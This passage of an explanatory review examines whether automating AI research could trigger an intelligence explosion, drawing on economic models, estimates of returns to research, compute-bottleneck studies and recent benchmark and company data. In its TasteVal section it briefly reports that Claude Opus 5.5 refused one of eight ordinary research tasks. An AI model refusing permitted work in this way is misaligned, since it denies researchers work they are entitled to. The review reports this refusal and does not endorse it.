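These are Forethought's very rough judgements. Forethought assumes that AI has fully automated the work in each loop and sets aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

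The slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration because their returns look higher. Each doubling of research effort on AI software has produced between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency, depending on the field. For chips, each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar, although those inputs included equipment as well as researchers' work. If robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can produce, and any improvement in their design raises the return above the threshold for acceleration. Scarce raw materials could lower that return.

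*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek, reaches a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. Across the models it considers, fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not bring it about on its own, so the research feedback loop is the least certain to accelerate, even though it could start soonest and run fastest.

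Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely digital and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate training data. Chip design depends more on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on to apprentices, and testing a chip means making one. Chip production would come last, because it needs capable robots.

### How weak loops can accelerate together

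A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate alone may do so when combined with another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in each can make research in the others more productive.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chip technology raises its own speed of improvement by 0.8 percent and the other's by 0.3 percent. Steady exponential growth requires speed to rise by 1 percent for each 1 percent improvement. If only software improves, its speed rises by 0.8 percent, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If both improve together, the speed of each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last.

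With more sectors, the same calculation needs a table of numbers showing how strongly each sector affects itself and every other sector. These effects combine into a single number, the table's dominant eigenvalue. When all the sectors improve together in the proportions that the network tends to settle into, each 1 percent rise in a sector's level raises its speed of improvement by a percentage equal to the eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

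Each loop must speed up the other. If better software speeds up chip research but better chips do nothing for software, the eigenvalue stays at 0.8 and there is no lasting acceleration. When each loop falls short alone, the product of the two cross-effects must exceed the product of the two shortfalls. In the example, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

Some of the feedback is financial. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. In the version of the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of these channels are added together. If the software loop contributes 0.7 and two financial channels contribute 0.2 each, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. They point out that a single company can have such a loop even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. The loop is hard to measure because AI companies have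 relied largely on funding from investors who expect future revenue.

Acceleration of this kind would still be self-sustaining if AI built the chips or earned the money to buy them, because the chips would no longer be an outside input. But it wouldn't be a software intelligence explosion, since the stock of chips would be growing.

In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The 5 percent is the most interesting part because it suggests that small contributions from other sectors could matter a great deal. The six-year timeline is less informative because a real singularity would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero,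 and building a chip factory takes years.

### Efficiency and the shrinking share of human tasks

If bottlenecks matter less when automation is fast, AI research might accelerate before AI can do all of it. Tadepalli works out how fast automation would have to be for this to happen. In this October 2026 model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips do the research. AI can improve in efficiency, which is the amount of research a chip yields on tasks AI can already do, and in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. People have to do the remaining tasks, and no task can fully replace another.

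The table shows the model applied to an invented company with 100 human researchers and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. AI labour and research output are both in units of one human researcher.

| Company | AI labour | Tasks AI can do | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50% | 364 |
| With more efficient AI | 100,000 | 50% | 400 |
| With more capable AI | 1,000 | 95% | 1,100 |
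| With both | 100,000 | 95% | 29,400 |

Making the AI a hundred times more efficient raises output by only 10 percent, because people still have to do half the tasks. At that level of capability, even unlimited AI labour couldn't raise output above 400. Greater capability alone triples output, but then the company runs out of workers, since it has only 1,100 in total. The large gain requires both greater efficiency and greater capability.

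Lasting acceleration therefore depends on whichever kind of improvement is weaker. Tadepalli defines efficiency returns as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the equivalent number for the limit that human-only tasks place on output, which was 400 in the example. If AI could do 95 percent of the tasks instead of 50, that limit would rise to 40,000. Progress accelerates in the long run if both returns are above 1. People always keep some tasks in this model, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough.

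Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both with wide ranges that extend well below 1. In a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws, and knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

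The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, researchers can use the split of working hours between short and long tasks to calculate how much more work a longer horizon automates. In Tadepalli's main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

The figure of 3.45 is fragile because it depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Using all the tasks that took more than one hour lowers it to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. A system that can do longer and longer tasks of this kind may not get any better at choosing a good research direction, and tasks of that sort that only humans can do would then remain as the horizon grew.

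Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both returns were high enough. But the model treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as only more efficient at it, which may understate what such a system could discover.

### How far away the ceilings are

None of these loops can continue for ever. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much each could increase effective compute before reaching physical limits.

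Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start their software estimate from the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. They assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10^29 operations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement, or five factors of ten. The brain probably isn't the limit, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain evolved through blind search. They allow another 4 to 12 factors of ten for this, which makes 9 to 17 in total, with a midpoint of 13. The companion essay on the three loops uses 12.

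One estimate of the ceiling for chips uses Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. It assumes about ten erasures per operation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold before reaching that maximum. The current type of chip might improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed the maximum.

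Chip production depends on energy. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

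The chip figures come mostly from physics, while the software figure is mostly guesswork. If a model as capable as the assumed GPT-6 needed only 10^27 operations to train, 11 of the 13 factors of ten would remain. By Forethought's conversion, the full 13 equal about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which may be less than the number suggests.

Progress could stop well before any physical limit. Ord points out that the available training data may lack important information, and that limitations of the first AI system in the series could stall progress early. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

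A more distant ceiling allows much more acceleration, but the acceleration may not last much longer. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes three months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Progress would reach a ceiling of a thousandfold improvement after about 20 months, and a ceiling of a ten-trillionfold improvement after about 30. The extra ten months would contain 33 more doublings, the last of which would take about a day. That is close to the fastest pace Forethought considers theoretically possible, about 100 times the recent pace. In practice, progress would probably slow down as it approached either ceiling.

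So "sustained" can mean that acceleration lasts a long time or that it produces a large total improvement, which takes less time when acceleration is fast. Progress can also speed up again after software reaches a low ceiling. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and advances in chips and their production later start another, slower explosion.

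## Historical data and statistical estimates of returns to research

The models need a value for r, the returns to research, but AI has not yet done enough research on its own for anyone to measure r directly. Economists have instead estimated returns from the history of human research. The longest record is of world population, which is relevant because for most of the past a larger population produced more inventions, which in turn made it possible to feed more people.

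### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a simple model of this loop. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. Kremer also assumed, following Malthus, that food supply limits population, so better technology soon leads to more people instead of richer ones. Together, these assumptions give

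growth rate of population = constant × population

If population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. Population therefore follows the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so it would become infinite by a fixed date.

Kremer's figures begin in 1,000,000 BC with a population of 125,000, growing by about 0.0003 percent a year. In 1960 there were 3 billion people, and growth was 2 percent a year. Population had risen about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold, which is broadly what the model predicts. The oldest numbers are very uncertain, and population stagnated or fell during some wars and plagues. But the growth rate clearly rose over the long run, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found faster technological change in those that started with more people, though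 there are only a handful of such cases.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had noticed the same pattern in 1960. They fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, to a curve that rises to infinity at a final date. On this curve, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date. The best fit put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* calls the model "surprisingly accurate". The table compares the curve with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

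| Year | Fitted curve, billions | Population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

In 2026 the world has a little over 8 billion people, but the curve stayed close to the real figures for decades after its publication. In 1987, Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that this was still true in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break from the curve to around 2000. But the growth rate had stopped rising in the 1960s, so anyone who compared only population size with the curve would have missed the change for about thirty years.

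*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Kremer's explanation fits the timing better. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes gradually rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth did slow while the world was getting richer, whereas we would expect the world to have been getting poorer if food had been running out.

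Later research supports the Malthusian part of this account. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that, between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards. Later growth models have generally kept the link between population and ideas. They also let parents choose how many children to have, and some include property rights, which allow inventors to profit from their work.

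The population record shows that a loop between researchers and technology can accelerate for a very long time, even through wars and plagues, and that it can stop without reaching any physical limit. This loop stopped when better technology no longer led to more people. AI may not have the same weakness, because a company that makes its AI more efficient can run more copies at once, although it might prefer to use the spare compute to serve customers.

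### Eighteen times as many researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence against sustained acceleration comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), later published in the *American Economic Review*. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This method counts money spent on laboratories and equipment as if it had paid for people.

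Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or steady growth of about 35 percent a year. They added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment suppliers. The effective number of researchers rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell eighteenfold, halving about every ten years. Across the whole industry, the fall ranges from eightfold on the narrowest measure of these companies' chip research to 26-fold on the broadest.

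They found declines almost everywhere they looked. The table gives some of their results, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The last column is 1/β, which equals r if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
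| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |

Thorstad cites the eighteenfold fall as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, and adds that a billion dollars of medical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s.

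Chips have by far the highest r in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. Bloom and colleagues explain that the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips rose quite slowly relative to the progress made, but demand for chips was so strong that companies kept expanding their research. Each expansion used up more of the easier ideas.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Maintaining that pace therefore took about 14 percent more researchers for each doubling of transistors. If AI systems had been doing the research, and each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of AI systems, the research workforce would have grown by 100 percent each time instead of 14 percent. Progress would then have become about 75 percent faster with every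 doubling, even though the yield per researcher would still have fallen by about 12 percent each time.

So progress can accelerate even while the yield per researcher falls. This example is too optimistic as a forecast for chips, because the measured effort included equipment that a larger AI workforce would not have supplied.

The low r for the US economy doesn't contradict the population record either. The threshold for acceleration is 1 only if each doubling of technology adds one doubling of researchers. In Kremer's model, if a third of output goes to landowners, each doubling of technology allows three doublings of population, so acceleration requires r above only about a third. Including capital and lowering land's share to a tenth reduces the threshold to a tenth. The US estimate of 0.29 is between those two thresholds, so we can't tell whether growth in Kremer's model would have accelerated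 with the modern figure.

### Doubts about what the data measure

Clancy reports considerable agreement about what the data show in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. The debate is intense, but it is more about what causes the pattern.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed data on the US economy and found that research effort and productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. When two series both rise so smoothly, it is hard to tell how much either influenced the other. The 66 yearly observations are about as informative as three independent ones for estimating the two parts of r separately (the effect of extra researchers, λ, and the growing difficulty, β). The data couldn't rule out, at the usual level of statistical confidence, that research effort had no effect on productivity. If it did have an effect,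 the estimate of r is about 0.25, close to the earlier one.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* disputes the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to US Census records for all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as in the earlier work. But patents per research dollar rose. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more by the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to have faster productivity growth. The part of growth that patents did not explain declined.

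Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth may not be patented. Their finding also matters less for r than their title implies, because r compares research with growth in a technology, not with a count of ideas. Bloom and colleagues wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Still, if regulation or weak competition held back growth in the wider economy, the economy-wide figure would be a poor guide to research on algorithms, where a company can use an improvement immediately.

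### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues therefore also estimated r for software directly. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works only if both have grown steadily for a long time. For example, a team of constant size that made any progress would have an infinite r by this method, however quickly it was running out of ideas.

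The researchers had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and output by gains in efficiency, which they estimated from gains in Elo rating at about 100 points per doubling. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A statistical model that allowed for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to use a neural network, gave 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still plausible.

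For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure per field for the average speed of progress. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. The SAT solvers in the table are programs that check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints.

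| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The data behind that result are weak. The two-year doubling time comes from a study's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law.

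With so little data, the results depend partly on what the researchers assumed beforehand. They started with a wide range for r, from 0.03 to 37, centred on 1. One observation per field narrowed this range considerably but was not enough to test whether the underlying model was right. The resulting ranges also depend on the number of authors being a good measure of research effort. If it isn't, the true uncertainty is larger.

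The separate estimates of λ and β are even less certain. In computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. But the 90 percent range runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so it includes both severe duplication of effort and researchers who make each other far more productive. Forecasts of when growth would reach infinity depend on these separate values, so they are less reliable than forecasts of whether progress would accelerate at all.

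*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes the software evidence with a single value of 1.25 for r. Tadepalli's 2026 model uses a lower central estimate, 1.07, for efficiency. The difference is small compared with the ranges in the table.

### From past software to a software intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson adjusted these estimates to fit an AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips. They gave most weight to computer vision and mentioned a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI which suggested that r was at least as high for language models. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by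 the second gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson treat this figure with great caution, and the same method gave almost three times the fitted value for Stockfish.

They then considered two kinds of progress that such figures leave out. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting and tools, multiply the gains from better training. AI systems also gain new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. Each might double r, so their best guess for its current value is roughly 1 to 4.

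Eth and Davidson's most important adjustment, however, lowers their estimate to about 0.5 to 2. In the past, researchers had more compute every year, which let them run more experiments and discover algorithms that only work at larger scales. With a fixed stock of chips, they might run out of good ideas sooner.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles, their compute for experiments grows tenfold, and efficiency doubles 1.4 times. If the efficiency gains came entirely from the added researchers, r is 1.4. If researchers and compute contribute equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the combined input has risen about 4.5-fold, and each doubling of it has produced only 0.65 doublings of efficiency. Doubling the number of researchers alone would produce 0.32 doublings. For a software intelligence explosion,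 the 0.65 figure applies if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour, and the 0.32 figure applies if they reduce it only for AI labour.

Values of r from 0.5 to 2 lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, and that research labour can double without any duplication of effort. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so efficiency rises eightfold in seven months and doesn't double again until month 15. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and efficiency would reach infinity in less than three and a half months. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is at least decently likely if nobody acts to prevent it. Their range supports the claim that one is possible, but is weak evidence of how likely it is, because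 the adjustments that produce the range are judgements and are about as large as the effects that the statistics measure.

Another problem with the computer vision estimate is that it concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Training and running efficiency have often improved together, but they may not have the same r.

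### Four AI companies and two opposite answers

Even a high r is not enough for an intelligence explosion if a lack of compute holds AI researchers back. Economists had mostly relied on factory data for the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024.

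Whitfill and Wu compare changes in the price of compute, relative to researchers' wages, with changes in how much compute AI companies used per researcher. When they measured compute in the ordinary way, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that researchers and compute are good substitutes. If so, AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of chips.

As leading models grow, a given amount of compute is enough for fewer experiments on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

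The same history can imply an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers above or below 1, depending on whether compute is measured by its total amount or by the number of experiments it allows at the scale of the leading model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the company's leading model also needs 1,000 times as much compute to train. An experiment at that scale has become 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the company can run only a tenth as many per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 0.5.

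Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for ordinary compute, but adding the size of the leading models to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were right. This is a reasonable argument for taking the experiments version seriously, but the data for that version are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of possible large experiments the same for every company in every year, although the analysis needs to measure that number.

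The estimate from the other version is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as similar, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. Any value below 1 implies a maximum research speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.89 would put that maximum at about 300 times the original pace. A limit that high might hardly matter in practice, but it is still a very different result from the 2.58 estimate, which implies no maximum.

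The remaining data also involve a lot of guesswork. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data cover only four companies, all growing quickly over the same few years, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Research effort may be a result of progress as well as a cause, because people and money move into fields that look promising. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. To help separate cause from effect, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed research effort on Stockfish without otherwise affecting its progress, but they found nothing suitable.

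Data on human researchers may also be a poor guide to AI researchers. A new human researcher takes years to train and brings different habits and knowledge, while a new copy of an AI system is ready at once but may make the same mistakes as the other copies. Whitfill and Wu's model treats all researchers as equally able, so it can't show whether cleverer or faster researchers would need fewer experiments.

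The size of the increase in research effort may matter most. Bloom and colleagues expect researchers to duplicate more of each other's work when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Eth and Davidson expect that the first AI able to automate all AI research could soon do the work of millions of top human researchers. None of the fields in these studies expanded that much so suddenly, so their data can't show how much of the extra work would be useful.

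## Experiments and company records on AI doing AI research

More direct evidence about AI doing AI research has begun to appear. Researchers have given AI systems and human experts the same research problems, and AI companies have published figures on how much of their work AI does and how fast their models improve.

### Claude against 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well someone designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, which is part of what AI researchers call research taste. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the study split the work between two AI systems. The system being tested described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, also designed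 experiments for Opus 4.8 to code and run.

There were eight tasks, each limited to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't leak, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to pick the 500 million tokens, out of about 5 billion from unfiltered web pages in nine languages, that best train a small language model to predict text. The pool contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, but every language counts equally towards the score.

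The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt takes 40 hours to reach a certain score and an AI system takes 20, the system's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison was fairly demanding for the AI system, since Jaffe and Sherburn took the best of at least two human attempts at each task but averaged the system's attempts.

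The multiplier of the leading AI systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has not accelerated in this way. Their score has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, on a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1.

The two measures can diverge because experiments bring diminishing returns. A researcher who matches the expert after 20 hours has another 20 to improve on that result, but may not get much further. The multiplier is closer to what is needed to model an intelligence explosion, because using compute twice as well is like having twice as many chips. The final score is a better guide to whether AI is getting results that people can't.

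Jaffe and Sherburn also made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It then used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher total cost. This bears on whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but the confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

### What short, checkable tasks leave out

In TasteVal, the AI system doesn't choose the problem or decide what counts as success, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. A company's researchers have to decide what is worth working on, often without a reliable measure of progress, and some ideas show their benefit only in very large training runs. If AI is improving more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, the three-month doubling time overstates how fast its research taste as a whole is improving.

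Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a clear score by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. The two multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so these results give no reason to think that AI is improving more slowly on the harder version.

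None of the AI systems invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 final solutions by how much they owed to published work, and it found no new structural component in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human solutions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a part. The test therefore can't show that AI is worse than people at inventing, but it does show that AI made its recent gains without inventing anything, so the trend could slow once the known techniques run out.

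The best experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from luck. The model rarely repeated an experiment, while the experts began by repeating a training run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

Another test, Anthropic's TASTE, covers some of the judgement that TasteVal omits. An AI system reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Researchers agree with the test's answers about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best system tested, agreed with the answers 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests a weakness, although the answers reflect researchers' preferences rather than how the research turned out.

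### From faster tasks to faster research

There is less controlled evidence on how much AI speeds people up, and it is older. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, but they were using early-2025 tools. The newer figures are mostly self-reports. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times.

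Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be longer than necessary or belong to projects nobody would have bothered with before.

Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how much faster research would go if people followed the model's advice.

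Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomized trial of how much productivity rises with each further gain in AI capability. An ordinary trial compares people with and without AI, so it doesn't measure this. If one AI system doubled researchers' productivity but its successor added almost nothing more, the feedback loop would be weak.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI did 26 percent of the company's research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If that share refers to staff time, supervision takes no time, and the other 74 percent of the work goes no faster than before, the change so far would let the same staff do only about 35 percent more work.

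Narayanan argues that people have read too much into Anthropic's chart. The chart's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so they would remain a bottleneck even if every task were automated. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

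That precedent is a good reason not to equate automation with progress. It is a weaker guide to what will happen in AI laboratories, because researchers can measure an improvement in training efficiency more easily than a software company can measure whether its customers are better off. How much the remaining human work matters also depends on whether that work keeps shrinking.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

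In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

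Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. On these lines, loss fell further in the nine months to November than in the three years before February. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

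A constant pace of research would not normally produce this pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, steady exponential growth in compute makes loss fall more and more slowly.

But the sevenfold figure also reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, so part of the later fall only regained a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model. If we average the fitted lines over the four years from late 2022, loss fell by about 0.047 a year, and the recent pace is a little over three times that.

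LessWrong forum member gw (2026) offers an explanation for the apparent acceleration that doesn't involve help from AI. According to *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and trained on progressively more compute. If so, steady research could look like a sudden acceleration because its results reached the models at the same time.

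The timing supports this explanation for the start of the fall. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. The models released around February must have begun training before most of that growth. AI could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2, released in November.

The record may also contain measurement errors. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the test sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how it was measured, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

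Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Broader measures of capability don't show the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason that METR researchers proposed as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, such as when they work through a problem before answering, and loss doesn't measure this. OpenAI's models could have improved steadily through better reasoning while pretraining stagnated. If so, the fall in loss mainly reflects a change in where progress came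 from, rather than a sevenfold change in its overall speed.

### One speed-up per company

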